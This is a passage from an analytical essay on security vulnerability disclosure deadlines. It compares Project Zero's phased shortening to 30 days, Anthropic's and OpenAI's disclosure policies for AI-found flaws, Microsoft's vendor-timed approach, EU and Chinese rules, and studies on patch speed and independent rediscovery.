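| January 2028: Full 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 |

The versions also give the vendor different incentives. If it released a patch on day *t*, before the deadline, 90+30 gave employers 30 days to install it before the details came out, regardless of *t*. A vendor that mainly wanted to delay publication did best by patching on day 90, which kept the details private until day 120. Under Full X, employers have *X* − *t* days, so each day the vendor takes leaves them one day less to install the patch. If the patch comes out on day 47, they have 43 days under Full 90 and 13 under Full 60. Under Full 30, the details come out 17 days before the patch,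 so thieves can read about the flaw while employers have nothing to install.

This incentive has already failed once. The 2020 trial offered the same reward for early patches, and Willis saw little response. Nearly all vendors were already meeting the 90-day deadline then, so they could carry on as before. The deadline will now fall, and carrying on as before will be harder at 60 days, because 21 of the 57 fixes listed for 2026 in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* table took longer than that.

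Silvanovich says the team chose a gradual schedule because vendors told it that an immediate cut would expose users while vendors were still improving their processes. An immediate cut could also lead vendors to put Project Zero's reports ahead of worse flaws that others had reported, or to give up on a deadline they could not meet.

### The exceptions

Project Zero makes a few exceptions to its standard disclosure period. If attackers are exploiting a flaw, the period is seven days. If somebody else has already published the details, Project Zero may publish too. A vendor may always ask it to publish early. The team can also grant more time if disclosure would probably cause widespread harm that a delay would help prevent.

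Project Zero's policy page says that the team has granted such exceptions five times in 12 years, whereas its older FAQ lists ten issues with extended deadlines. The two counts probably agree, because the ten issues fall into five groups:

- a flaw from 2016 that the team titled "task_t considered harmful" (145 days)
- Spectre and Meltdown, a family of flaws in processors (216 days)
- a Windows flaw from 2020 that attackers were exploiting (23 days, against a limit of seven)
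- three exploited flaws from October 2020 (98 to 101 days, also against a limit of seven)
- four flaws from 2023 in Samsung's Exynos modems (136 to 174 days)

The ten exceptions make up less than half of one per cent of the 2,103 issues. They were long, though, and four concerned flaws that attackers were already using, for which the team otherwise insists on the fastest response. Publishing the list makes it harder to grant favours quietly and shows a vendor that wants more time how unusual its case would have to be.

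According to the older FAQ, if a vendor announced that it would not fix a flaw, Project Zero published the details immediately instead of waiting for the deadline, along with an assessment of the vendor's answer. The team reasoned that it was no longer keeping the report secret while waiting for a patch. A vendor therefore could not gain time by calling a finding invalid. Silvanovich does not list this case among the exceptions that remain under Full X.

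### Anthropic's shorter and more flexible deadlines

Anthropic uses its Claude AI models to look for flaws in other people's software, both open-source and, with permission, closed. Three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the company's disclosure periods for reports sent on or after January 1, 2027. The period falls from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for all others.

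Anthropic's reason resembles Project Zero's. A 90-day period was based on the assumptions that people wrote fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Anthropic no longer believes either. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* contains the full rules, which leave much more to judgement than Full X does.

| | Project Zero from February 2, 2027 | Anthropic, for reports from January 1, 2027 |
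|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 60 days | 30 days |
| Lower severity | 60 days | 45 days |
| Attackers already exploiting it | 7 days | 7 days, and perhaps 7 more |
| Extra time on request | Rare exceptions, listed publicly | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress |
| After a patch | No added wait | Usually 30 days before full technical details |
| Vendor does not reply | No change | Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days |

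If Anthropic had found the payroll flaw and the vendor agreed that it was serious, the vendor would have 30 days to patch it, or 44 with an extension, so its patch on day 47 would still be late. If the vendor patched it on day 20, the full details would normally come out on day 50.

The wording is confusing on this last point. Anthropic aims to share "details" after the deadline or after a patch, whichever comes first, but it also says it will usually wait 30 days after a patch before publishing "full technical details". Presumably it will publish a brief notice first and the full details later. VulnCheck, a security company, complained in June 2026 that an earlier version of the policy seemed contradictory.

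Some repairs will take longer than the policy allows. For critical infrastructure and flaws in internet standards, Anthropic says it will agree on a timetable with the vendor. The new periods also do not apply to findings that no human has reviewed, and Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that the company did not say which deadline those findings follow. Many findings may be affected. By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings, and 3,225 of them had gone to maintainers without a check by an outside security firm, though its own staff may have reviewed some of those.

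### Reports that stayed secret past the deadline

Anthropic also said in November that it was still holding serious reports that had passed its existing 90-day deadline. It was giving the maintainers another 30 days, until at least mid-December, before publishing.

Outsiders had noticed the problem months earlier because Anthropic publishes a dated hash for each finding. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the finding's details. Nobody can feasibly work out the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can run the same calculation and confirm that they match. Outsiders can use the dated hashes to count the findings Anthropic is holding back without learning what they are. In June, VulnCheck counted ten findings that were still secret after 90 days, and expected another 168 to reach that point within 30 days.

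Anthropic may have waited out of consideration for maintainers and users. Volunteers maintain many of the 680 projects that had received reports, and by November maintainers had patched only 629 of the flaws. Publishing on time would have exposed those projects' users to attacks. But a maintainer who sees one deadline pass without consequences has less reason to hurry before the next. Zorz observes that the overdue flaws had already outlasted a 90-day deadline, three times as long as the new one. If Anthropic was reluctant to publish after 90 days, it will find publishing after 30 harder, unless better patches from its models speed up the repairs.

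Project Zero must also be willing to enforce its deadlines against its employer, Google, because many of the flaws it finds are in Google's products. On November 3, 2026, its public table listed six flaws that vendors had not fixed by the deadline. Five were in Google's Android and Pixel products, and the oldest of those reports had been open for 231 days. The list is embarrassing for Google's repair teams, but it is good evidence that Project Zero does not hide its employer's failures.

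### Should a more serious flaw have a shorter deadline?

Anthropic sets shorter deadlines for serious flaws, and in 2010 Google proposed a 60-day limit for critical flaws only. Google's Project Zero now ignores severity when setting deadlines. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it.

Suppose a flaw would do damage *D* in an attacker's hands, and that on any given day there is a chance *r* that an attacker finds it independently. Keeping it secret for one more day then exposes users to an expected harm of roughly *rD*. Publishing before there is a patch exposes them to roughly *pD*, where *p* is the chance that publication gives the flaw to an attacker who would otherwise have missed it. Because both harms scale with *D*, a worse flaw makes the choice of date more important but doesn't determine whether the date should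 be earlier or later.

Severity matters if it changes another part of the calculation. Attackers probably search harder for flaws that let them take over a machine than for ones that crash a program, which would make *r* higher for serious flaws and count against Silvanovich's claim. Two deadlines may also give a maintainer with fifty open reports a rough order of work, while a single deadline might push a trivial flaw ahead of a dangerous one that arrived a day later.

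But somebody has to decide how severe each flaw is, and the vendor has an interest in the rating. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree, so a maintainer who rates a flaw "medium" where Anthropic rated it "high" gains 15 days. Most maintainers may rate flaws honestly, but the rule gives them a reason not to, and it brings back some of the negotiation that Project Zero wanted to end.

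The flaws the two finders report also differ in severity. Project Zero says it only reports flaws of substantial severity, so it loses little by treating them all alike. Anthropic reports thousands of flaws, and some are minor. Each policy seems reasonable for the finder that uses it.

### Should the finder wait after a patch?

Anthropic waits 30 days after a patch is released before publishing detailed attack instructions, so that users have time to install the patch. Project Zero used to do the same but has stopped. Because attackers can now study a patch so quickly, Silvanovich thinks the wait protects almost nobody and creates "a false sense of secrecy".

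The disagreement is partly about which attackers to worry about. The details of the payroll flaw were effectively public to skilled attackers once the patch came out. The 30-day wait only holds back less capable attackers, who rely on others to publish a working method, and AI models are making that group smaller.

Labelling a security patch "maintenance" also hurts defenders, because it gives them no information about the risks. Project Zero's FAQ says that defenders ask for this information and rarely have the resources to study a patch as closely as attackers do. This argument is weaker if the vendor publishes a clear advisory with the patch, because employers then know to install it quickly and attackers still have some work to do before they can exploit the flaw.

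Anthropic keeps the wait mainly for open-source software, where it seems to protect least. The repaired code is usually public, and Project Zero has long treated a public code change as roughly equivalent to disclosure. But open-source fixes are also among the slowest to reach users, because other projects and companies copy the code into their own products and must update each copy. Anthropic can at least shorten or lengthen the wait case by case, whereas Full X allows the same total time whether a fix reaches users quickly or slowly.

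### Why a date set in advance works on the vendor

The main argument for deadlines is that delay mostly harms people other than the vendor. Repairing the payroll flaw takes engineers away from work that brings in money, while any stolen salaries are mostly other people's loss. As long as only the vendor and the finder know about the flaw, the vendor loses almost nothing by waiting, and it can sincerely intend to fix the flaw and still put it off every month. Project Zero's decade of letting vendors choose the date fits this account.

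A deadline gives the vendor a reason to avoid delay, because after day 90 customers can see that it knew about the flaw for three months and can ask what it did. A finder who negotiated each case might get one flaw fixed sooner, but a vendor that expects the same deadline for every report has reason to improve its whole process, by hiring people to handle reports, automating its tests or releasing updates more often.

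The finder has to set the date before any dispute starts. If she first mentions publication in the third month, after several ignored emails, it sounds like a threat, and the vendor may treat it as one. A standing policy doesn't sound like a threat, because every vendor receives the same notice with the first report. CERT/CC similarly recommends declaring policies in advance because surprises damage cooperation.

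Fairness is another reason to give every vendor the same deadline. If deadlines were negotiable, a large company with lawyers and a press office would usually get more time than three volunteers, although the volunteers probably need it more. Each extension would also give the next vendor a precedent to cite. With a fixed rule, the finder doesn't have to judge whether a vendor's excuse is true, which she often cannot do from outside. The rule is still harder on small projects, because they have fewer people to fix the flaw in the same number of days. Anthropic tries to offset this by including a patch with its reports where it can, and by agreeing on a pace with a project before sending it many findings.

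Deadlines can also distort a vendor's priorities. Project Zero admits in its FAQ that some vendors put its reports ahead of reports without deadlines. It argues that more finders should adopt deadlines, so that vendors go back to ranking flaws by impact and pay for enough staff to fix them all. Some projects set deadlines for themselves. GNOME, which makes a free desktop for Linux computers, cut its disclosure period from 90 days to 30 in July 2026, according to *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (Coopersmith, 2026).

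The last part of the argument holds however the vendor responds. Google explained in September 2010 that its 60-day limit was not meant as a punishment. It reasoned that after some time users are better off knowing enough to switch off a service, restrict access to it or question the vendor. An employer in the payroll example could close the self-service page, but would then have to take changes of bank details on paper. Only the employer can weigh that inconvenience against the risk to its staff, and it cannot do so while the vendor and the finder keep the flaw secret.

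This helps only users who hear the news and can act on it. The employer can close the page, but an employee whose salary depends on it cannot, and an employer without technical staff may never read the report. If the vendor misses the deadline, publication endangers these people most, and they had no say in the vendor's delay or the finder's rule. Defenders of deadlines accept that risk to the users of a few late vendors because they expect faster repairs for everyone else.

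## The case for letting the vendor set the timing

Many vendors reject disclosure deadlines because the users who bear the risk never agreed to them. These vendors want the finder to report the flaw privately and publish only when the vendor is ready, however long that takes. In an open-source project, the maintainers, who look after the code, would decide when to publish.

### Microsoft's argument

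Microsoft has argued since at least 2010 that the vendor should set the timing of disclosure. The premise is that publishing details before a fix exists exposes users to attacks that secrecy would have prevented. Under Microsoft's policy, *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, researchers let the vendor offer "fully tested updates, workarounds, or other corrective measures" before anyone publishes details. Microsoft (2010) accepted earlier publication only during active attacks, when advice on workarounds may help users, and still wanted close coordination with the vendor.

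Microsoft's *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015) gives the fullest version of the argument. Chris Betz, a senior director at the company's security response centre, wrote it after Google refused to wait two more days for Microsoft's patch. He said Google's decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'".

Supporters of early publication say it lets users protect themselves. Betz replied that "the vast majority take no action" and depend on the vendor for an update. In the payroll example, an employer without technical staff would still be waiting for the patch on day 90, while thieves had the script. Betz also thought repair times varied too much for a single deadline, since changing an online service is a different job from changing a ten-year-old platform on which tens of thousands have built applications.

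Betz's main evidence was that attackers exploit almost none of the privately reported flaws before the vendor fixes them, but exploit flaws published before a fix far more often. He gave no figures, and he counted only flaws that vendors had fixed, so one that a vendor had ignored for two years would not appear. His count would also miss attacks that nobody noticed, and Microsoft had conceded in 2010 that limited attacks might be happening without its knowledge.

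The argument depends heavily on how likely attackers are to find the flaw themselves. Again, *r* is the daily chance that they do, and *p* is the chance that publication gives the flaw to a new attacker. If the patch will arrive *T* days after the deadline, the expected harm to users is roughly *rTD* from waiting and *pD* from publishing, so waiting is better as long as *rT* is less than *p*. If *p* is 0.3, a finder should wait up to 300 days when *r* is one in a thousand, but only 30 when it is one in a hundred. Betz was in effect claiming that *r* is tiny, whereas Project Zero thinks AI models have made it much larger.

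The calculation also treats *T* as fixed, and a vendor that knows the finder will wait may take longer.

### What happened when finders waited

According to Project Zero, fixes were slow or missing during the decade or more when its researchers let vendors choose the disclosure date. The researchers also saw vendors get no better at sorting reports or at writing, testing and releasing patches.

This is strong evidence because the researchers had tried the policy vendors wanted. But they give no figures, and they were recalling the experience to explain why they switched to deadlines. The vendors they describe had also never worked under deadlines, and a company that has since learned to patch in 90 days might not go back to taking six months.

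Critics have also questioned Microsoft's motives. Errata Security's *A Call for Better Vulnerability Response* (2015), a reply to Betz's post published a day later, calls the policy Microsoft had pressed on the industry a decade earlier "self-serving". In *Google Discloses Details of an Unpatched Microsoft Vulnerability*, Schneier (2017) argued that the threat of publication is what gets vendors to patch, but also wondered whether Google's team felt pressure to find embarrassing flaws in competitors' products. Both suspicions are reasonable, but they don't show which policy is better for users.

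Microsoft does not give vendors complete control either. Betz said the company might publish a warning about another vendor's product before a fix was available if the details were already public, if attackers were using the flaw, or if the vendor did not respond to requests for discussion. A vendor that keeps replying but never fixes the flaw can therefore still control the date, which was also a weakness of RFPolicy.

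A finder who loses patience with this arrangement may give no warning. In spring 2026 a researcher using the name Chaotic Eclipse published several unpatched Windows flaws within about a month, some of them in Microsoft's antivirus and disk-encryption software. According to The Hacker News (2026), the researcher blamed a breakdown in how Microsoft handled disclosure. Microsoft's *A shared responsibility* (2026) says nobody had shared the details with the company beforehand. Its security teams had to develop updates while attackers could already read about the flaws. The published accounts do not settle who was at fault, but the episode shows that vendor-set timing works only while finders trust the vendor.

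### What vendors told Project Zero

The vendors' concerns that led Project Zero to phase in Full X would not all disappear with a slower schedule.

A deadline can still lead a vendor to fix the less serious flaw first. Suppose Project Zero reports, with a deadline, that the payroll vendor's software reveals job titles, and a customer reports, without one, the missing check that lets thieves redirect salaries. If the vendor's engineers can repair only one flaw this month, the deadline pushes them towards the job titles. Project Zero's answer is that all finders should set deadlines. That would remove the distortion, but the vendor would then have two repairs due at once and less freedom to postpone the trivial one. The answer works better if finders are selective. Silvanovich says the policy assumes high-quality reports, and that vendors may reasonably treat poor ones differently.

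A vendor may also give up on a deadline it can't meet. If it needs at least 80 days to fix a flaw, a 60-day deadline gives it no reason to finish in 80 days rather than 200. It still has other reasons to hurry, because once the details are public its customers are in danger and can complain.

Silvanovich largely accepts that a sudden cut would have exposed users. She writes that delaying disclosure still has short-term benefits, although they are shrinking. The schedule gives vendors nearly 14 months to prepare for the 30-day limit, but users benefit from that time only if vendors use it to speed up repairs.

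### Repairs that take longer than the deadline

Some repairs take months even when the vendor is trying hard. A chip maker cannot rewire a processor with an update, and a software workaround may require changes to every operating system that runs on it. Project Zero acknowledges that older designs and processes can make timely patches "incredibly challenging" for hardware vendors. It still applies the same deadlines to them and believes this has increased investment in hardware security. It relies on exceptions for the worst cases, such as Spectre and Meltdown. Silvanovich adds that all vendors should plan other ways to protect users, since attackers may find a flaw first.

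A flaw in a protocol, the set of rules by which different products communicate, affects every product that follows those rules. A vendor that changes only its own product may find that it no longer works with the others. In critical infrastructure, the vendor may finish a patch quickly, but a water company might have to wait for a planned shutdown to install it, and the deadline does not include that wait. CERT/CC and Anthropic both allow other timetables in such cases.

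Volunteer projects may lack people. By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use PHP, an open-source programming language. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time. From July to October 2026, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and also had to work through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

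The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) tells maintainers who receive a report that "you get to decide what to do next". That is kind advice for a worried volunteer, but it is incomplete if the finder has set a deadline, because the maintainer then decides only until the deadline expires.

More help can sometimes substitute for more time. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme pays researchers and gives them AI tools to turn findings into finished fixes. OpenUK, a British organisation for open technology, counts more than 30 participating projects, but considers the programme small compared with what OpenAI offers commercial customers.

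### When many vendors share a flaw

Letting the vendor choose the date makes little sense when a flaw affects many vendors. Suppose the missing check is in a component that 20 payroll companies have copied into their products. The first company to release a patch shows attackers how to rob the customers of the other 19. If they all wait until everyone is ready, the slowest company sets the date. If each company independently has a 90% chance of being ready by a given day, the chance that all 20 are ready by then is only about 12%.

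When a flaw affects several companies, the finder can report it to an outside coordinator, such as CERT/CC or a national equivalent. The coordinator tries to identify the affected companies, passes them the details, relays questions and proposes a common publication date. It cannot force anyone to write a patch, but CERT/CC's default of publishing after 45 days gives each company a reason to cooperate. Schneier's worry about Google does not apply to CERT/CC, because it sells no competing product.

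Each company that learns of the flaw early could leak it. Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports with third parties because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

### OpenAI's policy without a deadline

OpenAI, like Anthropic, uses its models to find flaws in other people's software, but it has not set a deadline for publishing them. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) states, "We do not commit to strict publication timelines." OpenAI usually publishes only after the vendor or maintainer has explicitly consented.

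OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) supports letting the vendor set the timing because the company expected its models to find more bugs, and more complicated ones, which might take more collaboration and time to resolve. Project Zero and Anthropic later cited the same growth in AI bug-hunting as a reason for shorter disclosure periods. OpenAI was considering the burden on maintainers, and the other two the speed of attackers. Both have increased, so the growth alone does not show whether the periods should be longer or shorter.

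The vendor still has no veto. OpenAI may publish without consent if there is credible evidence of attacks, if the vendor is unreachable, if it "has not acted with appropriate diligence", or if disclosure is essential to the public interest. It may also publish when the two sides disagree about the patch or the severity of a flaw. OpenAI decides what counts as diligence, so a vendor cannot tell on day 0 when OpenAI will decide it has taken too long. If the payroll vendor released its "maintenance" update on day 47 and then refused consent, the details might stay private for years, or OpenAI might publish them the following month.

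When OpenAI is the vendor, it similarly asks people who report flaws in its products to keep the details private while it works on a fix.

### The five-stage plan and the PHP flaws

In October 2026 OpenAI proposed a more detailed process for critical flaws in widely used software. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They test it partly by having AI models look for ways around it.
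2. Selected organisations get early notice, so that a hosting company, for example, can try out a temporary defence.
3. The group brings in governments.
4. Once the plans for the fix and its publication are firm, maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the release, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install the patch.

Whether an organisation hears early depends on how far it can protect others, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can keep a secret. Maintainers make the final decision. The group would reconsider the timetable if attackers used the flaw, if details leaked, or if a stalled repair was increasing the risk to users. The last condition is the closest the plan comes to a deadline, but it doesn't specify a number of days. OpenAI was still asking maintainers and others how long the private period should last.

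The plan grew out of two months' work on a pair of flaws in PHP that could let a stranger run code on a web server. Calif, a security firm using an OpenAI model, reported one of them on August 11, 2026, and the patches came out 71 days later, on October 21. A strict 45-day deadline would have made the details public on September 25, and a 60-day deadline on October 10, 11 days before anyone had a patch to install. The finders who set such deadlines also allow exceptions, and PHP would have had a good claim to one. The patches took that long even though the Foundation's security staff made the fix their top priority and eventually worked through weekends. The October repair was still incomplete, and *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that a November release had to finish it.

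The earlier history is much less favourable to maintainers. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of the underlying problem in 2024, while fixing an issue that outside auditors had found. Nobody then knew a practical way to exploit it. Each possible fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's extensions, and the security team needed consensus to choose one. Work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this "a structural failure" and says the team is moving towards majority decisions. No outsider had set a deadline in 2024, and the fix became urgent only when outsiders demonstrated an attack.

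The reports also suggest that others could find the flaw. The PHP Foundation received reports of the same root cause from OpenAI and Calif on the same day. Both were probably using OpenAI's models, which weakens this evidence. But Wiz, another security firm, found both flaws independently and reported them on August 24. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches.

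Secrecy then broke down just before the planned release. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, writes that rumours spread online and Calif accidentally published a video of its attack. Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the patch in advance, shipped it to its users before the official release. Attackers could then study the patch while everyone else waited for it. The PHP project brought its release forward by a day. Chainguard's chief executive said reports of attacks justified shipping early, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports do not withstand scrutiny.

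Greig reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release, which partly contradicts Betz's claim that users take no action. Greig also cites a count of at least 758,000 internet addresses running versions of PHP too old to receive updates. Waiting for a patch doesn't help the owners of those systems, who can protect themselves only if somebody tells them about the flaw.

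### Two laws that change who decides

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, takes some control of timing away from manufacturers once attackers are using a flaw. Since September 11, 2026, Article 14 has required a manufacturer to warn its national cybersecurity response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. The manufacturer must also send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available.

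These reports go to authorities and do not have to become public. But the manufacturer must also inform affected users, and the authorities may do so if it fails to in time. The payroll vendor therefore could not keep quiet until its patch was ready if thieves were already redirecting salaries. If nobody was exploiting the missing check, Article 14 would not apply, and the vendor and the finder would still have to settle the disclosure date themselves.

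China's 2021 regulations on vulnerabilities in network products prohibit finders from publishing a flaw before the vendor has provided a fix. A finder who thinks earlier publication is necessary must assess the matter with the vendor and report to two ministries. The ministries then decide, so a Chinese researcher cannot lawfully follow Project Zero's policy.

The same regulations require vendors to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them, so the state does not have to wait for a patch to learn of a flaw, as the public does. Finders may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the vendor, so a researcher in China who found a flaw in an American product could tell its maker but could not ask CERT/CC to coordinate the repair.

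## Do deadlines make users safer?

Supporters of deadlines expect vendors to patch sooner, while opponents expect attackers to learn of unpatched flaws they would otherwise have missed. Both can happen, so whether deadlines make users safer depends on which effect is larger, and that depends on how often attackers find a flaw while it is still secret.

### Project Zero's record

By July 29, 2025, Project Zero had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published 95 of them, or 4.5%, before users could get a patch. It gives a more detailed breakdown since February 13, 2015, when it introduced the 14-day grace period.

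| Outcome since February 2015 | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor fixed it within 90 days | 1,629 | 84.5% |
| Vendor fixed it during the grace period | 238 | 12.4% |
| Vendor did not fix it in time | 60 | 3.1% |
| Total | 1,927 | 100% |

Subtracting these figures from the overall totals leaves 204 flaws from before the grace period, of which the team published 35, or 17%, without a patch. A fall from 17% to 3% looks like a large improvement, but most of it could come from the change in the rule. A patch on day 95 used to count as a failure and afterwards counted as a success. Since February 2015 vendors have missed the 90-day mark itself for 298 flaws, or 15.5%, which is only slightly better than before. (Some of them might have finished by day 90 if there had been no grace period to use.)

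Full 90, the current rule, has no grace period. If vendors did not change their habits, the share of flaws published without a patch would therefore rise from about 3% to about 15%, even without a shorter deadline.

The figures also leave out some failures. They cover only flaws that Project Zero marks "New" or "Fixed", so they exclude flaws that the vendor refuses to repair, which are marked "WontFix". They also exclude flaws that attackers were already exploiting, which had a seven-day deadline.

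A more basic problem is the lack of a comparison group. Project Zero gave nearly every vendor the same deadline, so nobody knows how many of the 1,629 flaws vendors would have fixed within 90 days without it. The team says one vendor responded 40% faster over a seven-year period, measured on reports about the same product, and another doubled how often it released security updates. But the team chose these two vendors itself, and over seven years a company may also hire more engineers or automate its testing for unrelated reasons. Project Zero's researchers also often suggest code for the patch, which would speed up repairs even without a deadline.

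The results are hard to apply to other finders because Google is so influential. A vendor that misses Google's deadline can expect press coverage, but it may worry less about an unknown researcher with a small blog. Vendors may also have fixed the flaws Google reported faster partly by delaying fixes for flaws that other people reported without a deadline. And the figures count patches rather than attacks, so they don't directly measure whether fewer users were harmed.

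### What publication does to the speed of repairs

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) compared how quickly vendors patched public and secret flaws, a comparison missing from Project Zero's figures. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws. They found that publication made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one on any given day.

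To see how large that effect is, suppose a vendor has a 1% chance each day of releasing the patch for a secret flaw. The average wait is then 100 days. If publication raises the daily chance to 2.5%, the average wait after publication falls to 40 days.

The result depends on comparing similar flaws. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog that analyses software data, plotted figures from 2001 to 2003 that the researchers had released, and the raw curves went against the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. This may be because finders report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix dangerous flaws first. Vendors would then patch secret flaws faster on average even if publicity did speed up patching. Arora and colleagues found that vendors responded faster to severe flaws, so a fair comparison has to account for severity. It might still miss other differences between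 published and secret flaws.

The study also measures what happens after publication, when attackers can already read the details. A deadline is supposed to work earlier, by giving the vendor a reason to fix the flaw before the details are published. The study supports this only indirectly. If publication makes vendors hurry, they presumably dislike it and so have a reason to finish the fix before it happens.

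The study also found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that someone other than CERT/CC had disclosed, so it seems to matter who publishes. Deadlines probably work less well for finders without CERT/CC's or Google's standing.

### Why a vendor left alone patches late

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how long a body like CERT/CC should keep a flaw secret. Once the body sets this protected period, the vendor decides when to release a patch. In the model, the vendor typically patches later than is best for society, and a shorter protected period can push it to patch sooner.

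A much simpler model with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose that releasing a patch on day *t* costs the vendor *k*/*t*, because rushed work is expensive, and that each day without a patch does harm *h*. The best day for society is the one that minimises *k*/*t* + *ht*, which is day √(*k*/*h*). But the vendor bears only a share *s* of the harm, through lost customers for example, so it minimises *k*/*t* + *sht* and patches on day √(*k*/(*sh*)). If it bears a quarter of the harm, it takes twice as long as is best for society, so it patches on day 90 when the best day is day 45.

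Now the finder sets a 45-day deadline. If the vendor misses it, the finder publishes the flaw, and each further day without a fix does more harm than it would have before publication. The vendor bears a quarter of that harm too.

| Policy | Patch arrives | Total harm, in days of secret exposure |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline | Day 90 | 90 |
| 45-day deadline; publication doubles the daily harm | Day 64 | 82 |
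| 45-day deadline; publication quadruples the daily harm | Day 45 | 45 |

In the middle row, the deadline speeds up the vendor's fix by 26 days but barely helps users, because they spend 19 of the remaining days exposed to attackers who have read the details. Nearly all the benefit comes from deadlines that vendors meet. In this model, a vendor meets the deadline only if missing it would be very harmful, so a deadline works best when the finder would be most reluctant to publish.

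The risk of embarrassment weakens this conclusion. Bad press harms the vendor without hurting users, so it can make a vendor meet a deadline even if publication would help attackers only a little. That fits Project Zero, whose deadlines attract a great deal of attention.

Arora, Telang and Xu also found that a longer protected period does not always produce a better patch. This counts against the assumption behind Project Zero's 2020 trial that vendors would use the full 90 days to make more thorough repairs.

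They also allowed for users who can protect themselves with a workaround, such as an employer that closes the self-service page. These users gain from hearing about the flaw early, which is a reason to shorten the protected period. But the possibility of workarounds can sometimes raise the total harm, since users without one are still exposed.

### How much an unpatched disclosure helps attackers

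Project Zero thinks its disclosures do little harm even when no patch exists. Modern phones and browsers have several layers of defence, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws into an exploit chain. Project Zero typically publishes one flaw in such a chain. It argues that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could find another flaw or use one of the many others recently made public. A patch also tends to arrive soon after a missed deadline, and attackers who use a published flaw run a greater risk of detection.

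The team says that attackers reuse its disclosures of unpatched flaws about as often as those it publishes after a patch, but it gives no figures. With only 95 unpatched cases in more than a decade, a modest difference would be hard to detect.

The argument is also much stronger for some flaws than for others. Project Zero itself says that opportunistic attackers prefer published flaws that need little further work, such as design flaws and logic errors. The missing check in the payroll product is a logic error, and a thief could exploit it without any other flaw. Publishing it without a patch would be far more dangerous than publishing one of several flaws that an attacker must combine to break into a phone.

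AI weakens the argument for harder flaws as well. In RAND's 2017 study of secret flaws, the median time to develop a working exploit was 22 days, according to Federal Times. That work helped protect users after a disclosure. If a model can do most of it, attackers who could never have built an exploit chain by hand may be able to complete one from a published flaw. Project Zero last updated its account in July 2025, and Silvanovich does not repeat it in the announcement of Full X.

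### How often two people found the same flaw before AI

Before AI models could search for flaws, estimates of how often different people independently found the same flaw (rediscovery) ranged from a few per cent to more than 20%.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted how often a second party reported a flaw that a vendor already knew about. It found duplicate reports from a different party for 340 of 2,679 serious flaws in four products, or 12.7%.

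| Product | Flaws | Reported again by someone else | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, Google's web browser | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android, Google's phone system | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox, Mozilla's web browser | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

These are corrected figures. In the original version, published in July 2017, the researchers relied on labels in Chrome's records and counted some duplicates that came from Google's own automated testing or from one person reporting twice. The October revision lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each.

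In the RAND study, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart got a much lower figure from a private collection of more than 200 flaws, most of which the owners had kept secret for years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that the chance of someone else independently finding a flaw was 5.7% within a year and less than 1% within the first 90 days. (The VEP is the US government's process for deciding whether to tell vendors about flaws it has found.) At that rate, Microsoft's case for waiting looks strong, because a vendor that took an extra three months would add very little risk.

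Much of the difference probably comes from the data. Herr and colleagues studied popular products in which many people were looking for flaws, often for a reward. A private collection is more likely to hold flaws that its owners expected others to miss. In her slides on *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon warns that the results apply only to similar collections, and that comparing several private collections would have been better than comparing one with public records.

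Neither figure measures how often attackers find a flaw. Most people who report flaws to vendors are not attackers, and criminals who find a flaw have good reason to keep it secret. RAND could count a rediscovery only if it became public. Herr and colleagues could not count even a case as famous as Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL. Two groups found it independently within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credits only one of them.

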